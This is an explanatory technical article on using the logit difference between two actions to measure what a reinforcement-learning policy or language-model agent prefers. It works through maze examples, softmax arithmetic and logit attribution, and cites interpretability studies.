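# Logit differences between actions as a measure of what a reinforcement-learning policy prefers

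## Policies, action scores and expected return

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In many reinforcement-learning systems, a neural network takes in what the agent can observe and gives each available action a score, called a logit. The higher an action's logit, the more likely the agent is to choose it. To find out why a network favoured one action over another, researchers often start with the logit difference, which is the gap between the two actions' scores, and try to work out what produced it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or one choice of action in one situation. Work on logit differences starts with the last of these.

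### An agent at a junction

In a hypothetical example, an agent in a maze reaches a junction where it can turn left, turn right or go forward. Its network outputs logits of 2.0 for left, 1.0 for right and -1.0 for forward.

The *state* is a complete description of the world at a given moment, including the layout of the maze and the positions of the agent and the exit. The *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives, perhaps only a picture of the few squares ahead. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* notes that authors often write *s* for both, even when the agent has no access to the full state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example of an image of a door that could belong to many locations, each of which may require a different action. A network that receives only the current image must produce the same logits at every such door,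 while a network that also receives earlier observations can produce different ones.

An *action* is a move the agent can make. After each action, the environment enters a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, a single number. In this maze, the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 at every other step. An *episode* runs from the starting square to the exit.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on the state. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$.

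### From logits to a choice

A policy network for a small set of actions ends in a linear layer with one output per action, and those outputs are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities: it raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. With $z_a$ for the logit of action $a$,

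$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

At the junction, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 10.48. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.71 for left, 0.26 for right and 0.04 for forward (they add up to 1 before rounding).

Sutton and Barto (2018) call these scores "preferences" in their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, and write that a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward". They point out that adding 1000 to every preference does not change the probabilities. A logit of 2.0 for left is therefore meaningful only relative to the other logits, 1.0 and -1.0.

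There are two common ways to choose an action from the probabilities. *Greedy* choice takes the action with the highest logit, so the agent turns left every time it meets this junction. *Sampled* choice draws an action at random according to the probabilities, so over a hundred visits the agent would go left about 71 times, right about 26 times and forward three or four times. Sampling is useful during training because an agent that never enters the right-hand corridor cannot find out what is there. For this reason, Sutton and Barto generally require that no action's probability reach 0 or 1.

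Sampling also limits what a single observed turn shows about the policy. If the agent goes right, its logits may still have been 2.0, 1.0 and -1.0, with right having a probability of only 0.26. The network's computation explains why the probability was 0.26, but not why the random draw selected right on this visit.

All of this applies only when the agent chooses from a list of separate actions. When an action is a continuous quantity, such as the torque on a robot's joint, a typical policy network outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the agent draws its action from that distribution. The spread may also come from the network or from separate parameters, but in either case the network has no logits to compare.

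### Return, value and advantage

Logits describe the choice. To describe what follows from it, reinforcement learning uses the *return*, the sum of the rewards that come after a decision, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy gives an example that fits the maze well. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a return of $0.99^{15}$, or 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps gets 0.84. Discounting therefore favors shorter paths to the same reward. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count, and since no move at the junction earns an immediate reward, all three moves would have the same return.

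Suppose the left corridor is the 15-step route, the right corridor is the 17-step route, and the way forward is a 30-step detour. None of these routes has further branches.

Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, most definitions refer to the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. The *Q-value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy from then on. Averaging the Q-values in a state, each weighted by the probability of its action, gives the state value, which at the junction comes to 0.85. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus that average:

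$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

| Action | Logit | Probability | Steps to the exit | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.0 | 0.71 | 15 | 0.86 | +0.01 |
| Right | 1.0 | 0.26 | 17 | 0.84 | -0.01 |
| Forward | -1.0 | 0.04 | 30 | 0.74 | -0.11 |

Unlike the logits, the Q-values are in units of reward. Left and right differ by 1 in the second column but by only 0.02 in the fifth. Whether the two columns even rank the actions in the same order depends on how the network learned its scores.

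### What different agents compute

Agents differ in which of these columns their networks produce, so a value available for one kind of agent may not exist for another.

A *policy network* outputs a logit, or score, for each action. In the simplest training scheme that Sutton and Barto describe, the agent takes an action, then raises that action's score if the reward was above the average so far and lowers it if the reward was below. The scores of the other actions move the opposite way. The network can learn to act well this way without ever containing an estimate of an action's value.

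A *Q-network* outputs one estimated Q-value per action. The usual example is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from the screen image. At the junction, a well-trained Q-network would output about 0.86, 0.84 and 0.74, and the agent would take the action with the highest value, without needing a softmax. Q-learning, the rule used to train the network, teaches it to estimate Q-values for the best possible policy, whereas the definition above uses whatever policy the agent has. In this maze the two give the same values, because no choices remain after the junction.

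An *actor-critic* agent has a policy, the *actor*, which produces the logits, and a separate value estimate, the *critic*, which usually estimates $V(s)$. A3C, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, learns the two jointly. During training, the critic's estimate is the standard for judging whether the actor's results are good or bad. As Sutton and Barto note, choosing an action does not require the critic, so an engineer could delete the critic's output from a trained agent without changing how often it turns left. If the critic outputs 0.85 at the junction, that number is a forecast of the return, which may be wrong, and it did not itself produce the turn.

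The *decision transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Decision Transformer*) is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on stored episodes played by other agents. Its input is a sequence that repeats three items for each time step: the return still to come (the undiscounted sum of the remaining rewards), the state, and the action taken. The network learns to predict each action from what precedes it. During training, the return still to come is known because the episode is over. When the trained network acts for itself, the user instead supplies the return they want, for example 1 for success. This requested return is the *reward-to-go* (Chen and colleagues write "return-to-go", and Murphy uses "reward-to-go" for the ordinary return). After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the requested return, and the network predicts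 the next action.

A decision transformer with discrete actions also outputs logits, but it learns them by imitating recorded behavior. If it has fitted the recordings well, a probability of 0.71 for left means that about 71 percent of the recorded agents that were in a similar position and went on to earn the requested return turned left. Requesting a different return at the same junction can produce different logits.

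Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with plain imitators, which were given no requested return and trained on only the top tenth of the recorded steps, ranked by the return of the episode. With recordings from a middling policy for a simulated hopping robot, the decision transformer scored 67.6 and the imitator 65.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100. For a simulated walker, the decision transformer scored 74.0 and the imitator 78.8. Conditioning on a high return seems to have much the same effect as discarding the poor episodes, at least when recordings are plentiful. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the method as sequence modelling conditioned on return, which replaces the step-by-step value updates of Q-learning.

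### Parts of a network

A neural network processes its input in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*. A simple policy network might have two layers of 64 units between the observation and the logits. Networks that take images as input usually begin with convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in the image. In a plain stack of layers, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's output.

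Transformers work differently, and much of the vocabulary for explaining networks comes from them. A transformer handles its input as a sequence of positions, one for each item, and keeps a list of numbers for every position. That list is the *residual stream*. Layers do not overwrite it; they add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the resulting sum, which after $L$ layers is

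$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the encoded input. (They leave out a rescaling step, normalisation, to keep the formula readable.)

The two terms in the brackets are the outputs of a layer's attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An *attention head* moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position it can attend to, gathers information in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs sum to the attention term. The *MLP* then transforms the information at each position separately. In a transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, the final residual stream is therefore the sum of eleven terms: the encoded input, eight head outputs and two MLP outputs. The last linear layer maps this stream to the logits.

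One of the two main ways experimenters intervene on these parts is *ablation*, which replaces a component's contribution with zero or with its average over many inputs. If ablating a head lowers the logit for left, the head had been raising that logit, either directly or through later components.

*Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with the one from a run on another input, for instance one where the exit is visible on the right instead of the left. The experimenter then measures how far the output moves towards the other run's output.

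### Two questions about one turn

Suppose someone moves the exit, out of the agent's sight, from the end of the left-hand corridor to a place that only the right-hand corridor reaches. When the agent next arrives at the junction, it receives the same observation as before. Its logits are again 2.0, 1.0 and -1.0, and it turns left. If it has a critic, the critic again outputs 0.85, even though the return is now different.

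Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier explanations of reinforcement-learning agents often left it unclear which of the three they were about, and could mislead for that reason. The three differ in this example. The critic's 0.85 is a prediction. Why the agent turned left is a question about behaviour, and the answer has to come from the network and the input it received. To find the outcome of the turn, one has to look at the maze and the rewards that followed.

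## What the logit difference between two actions measures

At the junction, the network gives left a logit of 2.0 and right a logit of 1.0, so the logit difference between them is 1.0. Left is here the *target action*, the one to explain, and right is the *rival action*, the one to compare it with. Both logits have to come from the same state and the same run of the network. With $a$ for the target and $b$ for the rival, the definition is

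$$\Delta(a,b) = z_a - z_b.$$

The softmax gives this number an exact meaning. The probabilities of the two actions share a denominator, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)} = \frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_b}} = e^{z_a - z_b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z_a - z_b = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The logit difference between two actions is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At the junction, left's logit is 1.0 higher than right's, so left is $e^{1.0}$, or about 2.72, times as probable as right. Each additional unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.72 again, and each additional 0.69 of a unit doubles it. Differences also add up. Right's logit is 2.0 higher than forward's, so left's is 3.0 higher than forward's, which makes left about 20 times as probable as forward.

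This assumes that the agent samples from the plain softmax, but many language-model agents first divide every logit by a number called the *temperature*. At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, a difference of 1.0 becomes 1.43 and the probability ratio rises from 2.7 to 4.2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy choice, and only the sign of the difference matters.

### Why a single logit has no meaning alone

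Adding the same number to every logit, as in Sutton and Barto's example, changes neither the probabilities nor the differences between logits. Every exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are computed. A logit of 2.0 for left is therefore compatible with almost any behaviour. If the other two logits were 10, the agent would turn left about once in 6,000 visits, and if they were -10, it would almost always turn left.

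Joseph, in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, studied a small decision transformer that crosses a grid of moving obstacles by going forward, turning left or turning right. Joseph split each action's logit into contributions from parts of the network, but noted that the softmax makes single logits uninformative, and so switched to differences such as the forward logit minus the right logit.

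The mistake is easier to make when comparing two runs, because a rise in one logit looks like a rise in preference. The log probability of an action is its logit minus a term that depends on all the logits:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = z_a - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}.$$

If left gains 2 between two runs and every other action gains 2 as well, nothing has happened.

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this matters. It studies language models that begin a reply with a special token when they call a tool, such as a web search, and with ordinary text when they answer directly. On prompts that Qwen3-8B had answered with ordinary text, the tool-call token had an average logit of 25.11, but another token had a higher logit each time. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations raised the average to 32.50, and the model then called the tool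 on every prompt. On long customer-support conversations from a telecom benchmark, the same vector raised the tool-call logit by 19.42 on average, more than twice as much, yet only 70 percent of the text replies turned into tool calls. Explaining the remaining 30 percent requires the logits of the tokens that still had higher logits than the tool-call token.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the use of a single logit "somewhat unprincipled", though they find that it tends to work. They say it works better if the logits have a mean of zero, because a centred logit is the difference between an action's logit and the average logit of all the actions. Subtracting the mean turns left's 2.0 into 1.33, which is the average of its differences from all three actions (0, 1 and 3, counting itself).

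### Other quantities under the same name

Some papers use "logit difference" for something else. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, takes the logits of two runs of a digit classifier, subtracts one list from the other and computes the length of the result:

$$\lVert z^{\text{run 1}} - z^{\text{run 2}} \rVert_2.$$

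This measure is a distance between two runs, so it cannot be negative, and it does not compare a target action with a rival. In Nainani's experiments a lower value is better because it means an intervention has brought one run closer to the other. The distance is also not shift-invariant. If two runs have identical logits at the junction, adding 1 to all three logits in one run leaves the probabilities identical but gives a distance of 1.73.

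Gong and colleagues use yet another measure as a yardstick. Their "logit gap" is the average logit of one token on one set of prompts minus its average logit on another set. For Qwen3-8B, the gap is 32.28 - 25.11 = 7.17.

Logits can be compared across runs, provided the subtraction within each run comes first. *For What Reason?* (2026), a study of how language models encode causation, computes the logit of "able" minus the logit of "unable" on one input, does the same on a counterexample, and then compares the two differences. Subtracting within each run first removes any constant that the run adds to all its logits.

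### Probability, accuracy and KL divergence

With only two actions, the logit difference determines the probability completely. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes the point with a robot that either walks or jumps, where the softmax reduces to the logistic function:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The two quantities carry the same information here, but they respond very differently to a change.

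| Logit difference | Probability of target | Log probability of target | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | -0.002 | target |
| 3 | 0.953 | -0.049 | target |
| 0 | 0.500 | -0.693 | tie |
| -3 | 0.047 | -3.049 | rival |

Suppose an experimenter removes a component and the logit difference falls from 6 to 3. The component supplied half of the target action's lead, and removing it cuts the odds from about 400 to 1 to about 20 to 1, but the probability falls by less than 0.05. If the experimenter then removes a second component of equal strength, the difference falls from 3 to 0 and the probability falls by 0.45. Measured by probability, the second component looks ten times as important as the first, only because it was removed second. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the same 2-unit increase in a logit can raise the probability by anywhere from 1 to 40 percentage points, depending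 on the starting point. Log probability is also insensitive when the probability is close to 1, because it cannot rise above zero.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked language models whether an action was acceptable. In 59 percent of the examples, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1, where even a sizeable intervention barely changes the probability. Shi therefore used the logit difference, which still shifted by one to three units.

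Accuracy, or any other measure that records only the top action, loses more information. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B 100 prompts describing a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. "Defect" had the higher probability on all 100, but its average probability was 0.607, which for a single prompt would mean a logit difference of 0.43. The researchers planned to train a classifier to predict the model's choice from its activations, but couldn't because every label was the same. In *ReShap* (2026), a logistic regression on an Atari policy's choices failed for the same reason, because the policy always chose action 8 in the recorded game of Ms. Pac-Man. The logit difference can still vary between frames when the policy always chooses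 the same action.

*KL divergence* compares the whole output of two runs. It takes the log ratio of each action's probability in the first run to its probability in the second, and averages these ratios using the first run's probabilities as weights:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi'(a \mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after an intervention is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it detects side effects that a comparison of two chosen actions cannot. However, it doesn't show the direction of the change. It rises whether the intervention makes the agent more or less likely to turn left, and it also rises if the intervention only shifts probability among other actions.

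Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several of these measures and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. One of their reasons is that it cancels whatever affects both actions equally. In a maze, for example, a component might raise the logits of all three movement actions by the same amount relative to "pick up" and "drop", but this doesn't change the difference between the logits for left and right. Another reason is that the difference splits almost linearly among the parts of a network, so each part can be assigned a share of it.

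They also describe a typical false positive for this measure. The difference can grow because the target action's logit rose or because the rival's fell, and crude damage to a network often causes the latter. If the logit for right is 4 higher than the logit for left, and an intervention scrambles the network until all actions have about equal logits, left minus right rises from -4 to about 0, as if the intervention had supplied a reason to go left. Checking the two actions' log probabilities separately reveals the problem.

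Probability is also the better measure for some questions. An action with a one-in-a-million chance and one with a one-in-a-billion chance differ by 6.9 logits, but someone watching the agent would almost never see either. Averaging logit differences over many states can also mislead. If left leads right by 6 logits in one state and trails it by 2 in another, the average difference is 2, which in a single two-action state would give left a probability of 0.88. But the agent goes left only 56 percent of the time across the two states, and a greedy agent goes left in only one of them.

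### Which rival?

With three or more actions, the analyst has to choose what to subtract, and the difference between two logits doesn't reflect changes in the others. If the logit of forward at the junction rises from -1 to 3 and the other logits stay the same, the agent goes forward on 67 visits in 100 instead of 4, but the difference between left and right stays at 1.0.

The logit difference is correct both times because it measures only the preference for left over right, and left is still 2.72 times as probable as right after forward's logit is raised. But a researcher who tracks only this pair would miss that the agent has mostly stopped turning.

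There are three common alternatives. One is to compare the target with its strongest rival, whichever action that is. The result is positive exactly when greedy choice picks the target. Another is the *log odds against the rest*, which pools all the other actions:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{1 - \pi(a \mid s)} = z_a - \log \sum_{b \neq a} e^{z_b}.$$

The last term, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, is known as *log-sum-exp*. It acts as the logit of a single imaginary action whose probability is that of all the rivals together. The same device allows a comparison between two sets of actions, $A$ and $B$:

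$$\log \sum_{a \in A} e^{z_a} - \log \sum_{b \in B} e^{z_b}.$$

| Comparison | Forward at -1 | Forward at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left against its strongest rival | 1.00 (right) | -1.00 (forward) |
| Left against the rest | 0.87 | -1.13 |
| Turning (left or right) against forward | 3.31 | -0.69 |
| Probability of left | 0.71 | 0.24 |

A drawback of comparing against the strongest rival is that the rival can change. In the table, the difference falls by 2, but the strongest rival also changes from right to forward, so the two entries compare different pairs of actions. An analysis that splits the difference among components needs one fixed rival so that the shares before and after refer to the same pair.

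The log odds of the target action against all the others combined avoid the switch but depend on the number of actions. Atari games have up to eighteen joystick actions. If the target's logit is 2.0 higher than each of seventeen equal rivals, the target is the clear greedy choice, but its probability is only 0.30 and its log odds against the rest are -0.83. In general, these log odds are lower than the target's lead over its strongest rival by at most the natural logarithm of the number of rivals, which is 2.83 here. For a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens, the difference can reach 11.5.

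Many studies compare an action with one fixed alternative and defend the choice. Joseph concedes that forward minus right leaves an action out, but found that the logits of left and right rose and fell together, so either could stand in for the other. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) asked the language model Gemma-2-9B-it to pick 1, 2 or 3 and collect that many points, with a description of pain attached to 3 or of pleasure attached to 2. They measured the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", leaving out option 1. They also reported the probability of "2" among all tokens. This is a sensible safeguard when strong interventions can break a model, because probability may shift from both digits to gibberish while the difference between their logits stays the same.

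### Duplicate actions

If the agent also has a fire button that does nothing in the maze, its logits could be 1.0 for left, 1.0 for left-with-fire and 1.5 for right. Each left action has a logit 0.5 lower than right, but the agent still goes left 55 percent of the time, because the exponentials of the three logits are 2.72, 2.72 and 4.48. Atari joysticks offer such pairs of actions, and whenever firing has no effect in a game, both actions in a pair lead to the same place.

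Taking the log odds of plain left against all other actions gives an even worse result (-0.97), because it counts left-with-fire as an alternative to left. Treating the duplicates as a set fixes this. The log-sum-exp of 1.0 and 1.0 is 1.69, and 1.69 - 1.5 = 0.19, which matches the 55 to 45 split. Bianco and Shiller do this for digits, because a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may have separate entries for "2", for "2" after a space and for "2" after a line break. Shi sums the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" before taking the logarithm, and does the same for their opposites.

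This pooled number applies to an agent that samples its actions. A greedy agent with the same logits turns right every time, because no single left action has a logit above 1.5. Pooling also requires deciding which actions count as duplicates. If a monster stands in the left corridor, for example, left and left-with-fire are not duplicates.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom of choice, which states that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what other options are available. The softmax obeys this axiom for any fixed set of logits because, as the derivation at the start of this section shows, the other actions do not appear in the ratio. The standard objection concerns a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then paints half of its buses blue. If the commuter does not care about colour, the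 axiom gives car, red bus and blue bus a probability of a third each, whereas a real commuter would still drive half the time.

This problem takes a different form in a trained policy, because usually nobody adds actions after training. Suppose the network has learned to go left on half of all visits and splits those visits evenly between its two left actions. Each left action then has a logit 0.69 below that of the single right action. This difference would suggest an aversion to going left if it were read as a preference about direction, but the agent has no such aversion, and the difference arises only because two actions lead left and one leads right.

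### Forbidden actions

Some actions are unavailable in some states, for example when a wall blocks the way forward or the rules of a board game forbid a move. The usual solution is to apply a *mask* before the softmax, which replaces the logit of each forbidden action with minus infinity or a huge negative number so that its probability becomes zero. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) writes this as a softmax over only the actions that exist in the current environment.

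Masking other actions does not change the difference between two permitted actions, because the mask only removes terms from their shared denominator, which cancels. It does change an action's log odds against all the other actions combined. When forward has a logit of 3, left has log odds of -1.13, and masking forward raises them to 1.00 even though the network computes the same logits.

The logit difference between a permitted action and a forbidden one doesn't reliably measure preference. After the mask is applied, the difference is either infinite or determined by the large number the programmer chose. Before the mask is applied, it is finite but hard to interpret. If the same mask was used during training, the forbidden action always had zero probability in such states, so training never directly corrected its logit there. The logit's value is a by-product of what the network learned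 elsewhere.

### Continuous actions

When a robot draws its torque from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, there are no logits to subtract. Probabilities of exact values are zero, but the probability densities of two torques $a$ and $b$ still have a ratio, and its logarithm is the natural counterpart of a logit difference. The density at $a$ is

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(a-\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2}.$$

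(Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14.) The factor in front is the same for both torques and cancels, just as the softmax denominator did:

$$\log \frac{p(a \mid s)}{p(b \mid s)} = \frac{(b-\mu)^2 - (a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{(a-b)\left(\mu - \frac{a+b}{2}\right)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The sign of the log ratio depends on whether the mean $\mu$ is closer to $a$ or to $b$. For a fixed $\sigma$, the log ratio is linear in $\mu$, so an analysis that splits $\mu$ among components also splits the log ratio among them.

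With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the log density of a torque of 0.5 is 2.0 higher than that of a torque of 0.1. If the standard deviation doubles, the difference shrinks to 0.5 even though the mean is unchanged. A researcher who compares two states therefore has to check whether the mean or the standard deviation changed. The choice of comparison action is also more arbitrary than at a junction. A torque of 0.49 is hardly an alternative to 0.5, and their log densities are nearly equal whatever the network has learned.

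For many recent robot policies, even this ratio is hard to compute. A *flow-matching* policy starts from random noise and moves it towards an action in small steps, with the network predicting the direction of each step. It does not directly output a density. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) intervenes on such a policy and measures the squared error between the predicted steps and the target steps. This error measures how far the prediction is from the intended movement, but does not compare that movement with an alternative.

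### Actions that span several tokens

A language model acting as an agent writes its actions as text, and most actions take more than one token. In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play the cooking game Overcooked. At each step, their program lists the valid actions as phrases, such as "pick up the tomato" and "serve the dish", and has the model score each one. A phrase's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A softmax over these sums gives the policy.

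Consider two phrases that agree up to some point and first differ at token $k$. The shared tokens cancel. At token $k$ both phrases have the same preceding text, so the two candidate tokens compete in one softmax and their log ratio is a plain logit difference. From the next token on, the preceding texts differ. Each log probability then has its own denominator, and nothing cancels:

$$\log \frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)} = \underbrace{z_{a_k} - z_{b_k}}_{\text{same softmax}} + \sum_{i>k} \log p(a_i \mid s, a_{<i}) - \sum_{i>k} \log p(b_i \mid s, b_{<i}).$$

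Sometimes the remainder is negligible. Tan and colleagues report that their model splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The probability of "ch" is typically between 0 and 20 percent, and "op" then follows with a probability of 90 to 99 percent, so almost the whole decision happens at "ch". The remainder matters more when comparing "pick up the tomato" with "serve the dish". These phrases differ from the first word, but if the agent can also pick up lettuce or onions, the logit of "pick" minus the logit of "serve" compares picking up any ingredient with serving. The model chooses the tomato over the other ingredients three words later.

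Longer phrases also tend to get lower products, even if they describe the better action, because every token's probability is below 1. To correct for this, Tan and colleagues tried dividing the log probability by the number of tokens or by the number of words. They preferred words, because a token like "op" barely lowers the product and should not count as a separate step. *MARFT* (2025), a method for training several language-model agents together, includes both corrections.

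Dividing each action's log probability by its number of words can change the agent's preference. Suppose "pick up the tomato" has a log probability of -4.0 and "serve the dish" has one of -3.0. Without the correction, serving scores 1.0 higher, so the agent chooses it nearly three times as often. Dividing by their lengths of four and three words gives both actions a score of -1.0, so the agent is indifferent. The difference between the scores that enter the agent's final softmax is the one that describes its behaviour.

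In *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026), a grammar of valid commands masks the output one token at a time, setting the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescaling the rest. This preserves the logit difference between two permitted tokens in the same position, but it may change the probability ratio between two whole commands, because the rescaling factors can differ after the commands diverge. An action's probability in that work is the sum over all token sequences that amount to it, so an action with several spellings raises the same problem as an action with duplicate buttons.

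### Reading a preference from a language-model agent

Recent studies of such agents mostly avoid these complications by having the model express its decision in one token. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, placed the model gpt-oss-20b in a grid where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning off at many points, appended a fixed ending that forces an answer, and read the logits of "LEFT", "RIGHT", "UP" and "DOWN". They report probabilities, but the same four logits also give the logit difference between any two moves.

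The results depended heavily on when the measurement was taken. The move that the model would eventually make had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through, even though the grid stayed the same. For an agent that reasons in text, "the same state" therefore has to include the text so far, or the logit difference between two actions has no single value.

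The text can even outweigh the grid. When Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with partial reasoning from another, the move that matched the reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the grid got 0.13 to 0.17. In another test, they added one sentence claiming that the second most probable move was correct. If the eventual move had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the added sentence flipped the choice every time. A larger lead over the strongest rival made the choice more stable, but even at a probability of 0.95 or above, the sentence flipped it in 62.5 percent of cases.

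Part of the model's preference exists before it reasons. With no reasoning, the average probability of the eventual move was 0.66 when that move was "RIGHT" and 0.14 when it was "UP" or "DOWN". A model may favour one word over another for reasons unrelated to the situation, and the logit difference includes that bias. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a strong bias of this kind in three larger models, which cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when they answered without reasoning first. When the researchers replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral ones and kept the payoffs the same, the models no longer cooperated in every round. A logit difference between the two original labels therefore measured the models' response to the words at least as much as their response to the game.

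The chosen token can also be too narrow, which is the opposite error. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) compared a language model trained by reinforcement learning to call tools with its base model. When they passed the base model's activations through a dictionary of features learned from both models, the base model began to name the correct tool in 6.8 percent of its replies. It named the tool in ordinary prose and never produced the required format, which opens with a tool-call token. Shportko and colleagues found this because they scored the written replies. A count of replies that open with the tool-call token would have stayed at zero.

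## Splitting the difference among the parts of a network

In a transformer, simple arithmetic can show which parts of the network produced a logit difference of 1.0 in favour of left, because the last layer only multiplies and adds.

The last layer holds one list of weights for each action, the action's *readout vector*. To compute a logit, it multiplies each number in the final activation $h$ by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant. With $w_a$ for the readout vector and $\beta_a$ for the constant,

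$$z_a = w_a \cdot h + \beta_a,$$

where the dot stands for multiplying and summing (the *dot product*). Subtracting the rival's logit gives

$$z_a - z_b = (w_a - w_b) \cdot h + (\beta_a - \beta_b).$$

The vector $d = w_a - w_b$, which Joseph calls the *preference direction*, is the same in every state. Moving an activation along it raises the target action's logit relative to the other action's, while a move of any size at right angles to it leaves the logit difference unchanged.

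The final residual stream of a transformer is the encoded input plus the outputs of all attention heads and MLPs. The dot product of $d$ with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products, so the logit difference splits too:

$$z_a - z_b = d \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(d \cdot \text{attention}_k + d \cdot \text{MLP}_k\right) + (\beta_a - \beta_b).$$

This is *logit attribution*, which many papers call "direct logit attribution". Suppose the network at the junction has one layer with two heads and a residual stream of two numbers. The readout vectors are (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, so the preference direction is (1, -1), and the constants are zero.

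| Component | Output | Contribution to left minus right |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded input | (0.3, 0.2) | +0.1 |
| Head 0 | (1.5, 0.1) | +1.4 |
| Head 1 | (0.1, 0.8) | -0.7 |
| MLP | (0.1, -0.1) | +0.2 |
| Sum | (2.0, 1.0) | +1.0 |

The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two actions, so each part's contribution multiplies those odds by some factor. Head 0 multiplies the odds of left over right by four, and head 1 halves them. An MLP's contribution can be split further because its output is a sum over its neurons. The split doesn't work for the log odds of one action against all the others, because the log-sum-exp of the other actions' logits is not a linear function of $h$.

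The arithmetic works for any linear readout. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that give each text a single reward, uses it to divide the difference between two texts' rewards among the parts of the model.

Part of a network can contribute to the logit difference through a bias towards one action rather than a response to the situation. In the Llama model that *For What Reason?* examined, the attention outputs of five layers pushed towards "unable" whether or not that was the right answer, and those of four others mostly pushed towards "able". An analyst who looks at only one input could easily mistake such a bias for a reaction to that input.

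### Layer normalisation

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before the last layer. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the mean of the stream's numbers, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies learned weights and constants. All of these steps except the division are linear, so an analyst can merge them into the neighbouring layers. The division is harder to handle because $\sigma$ depends on every component's output.

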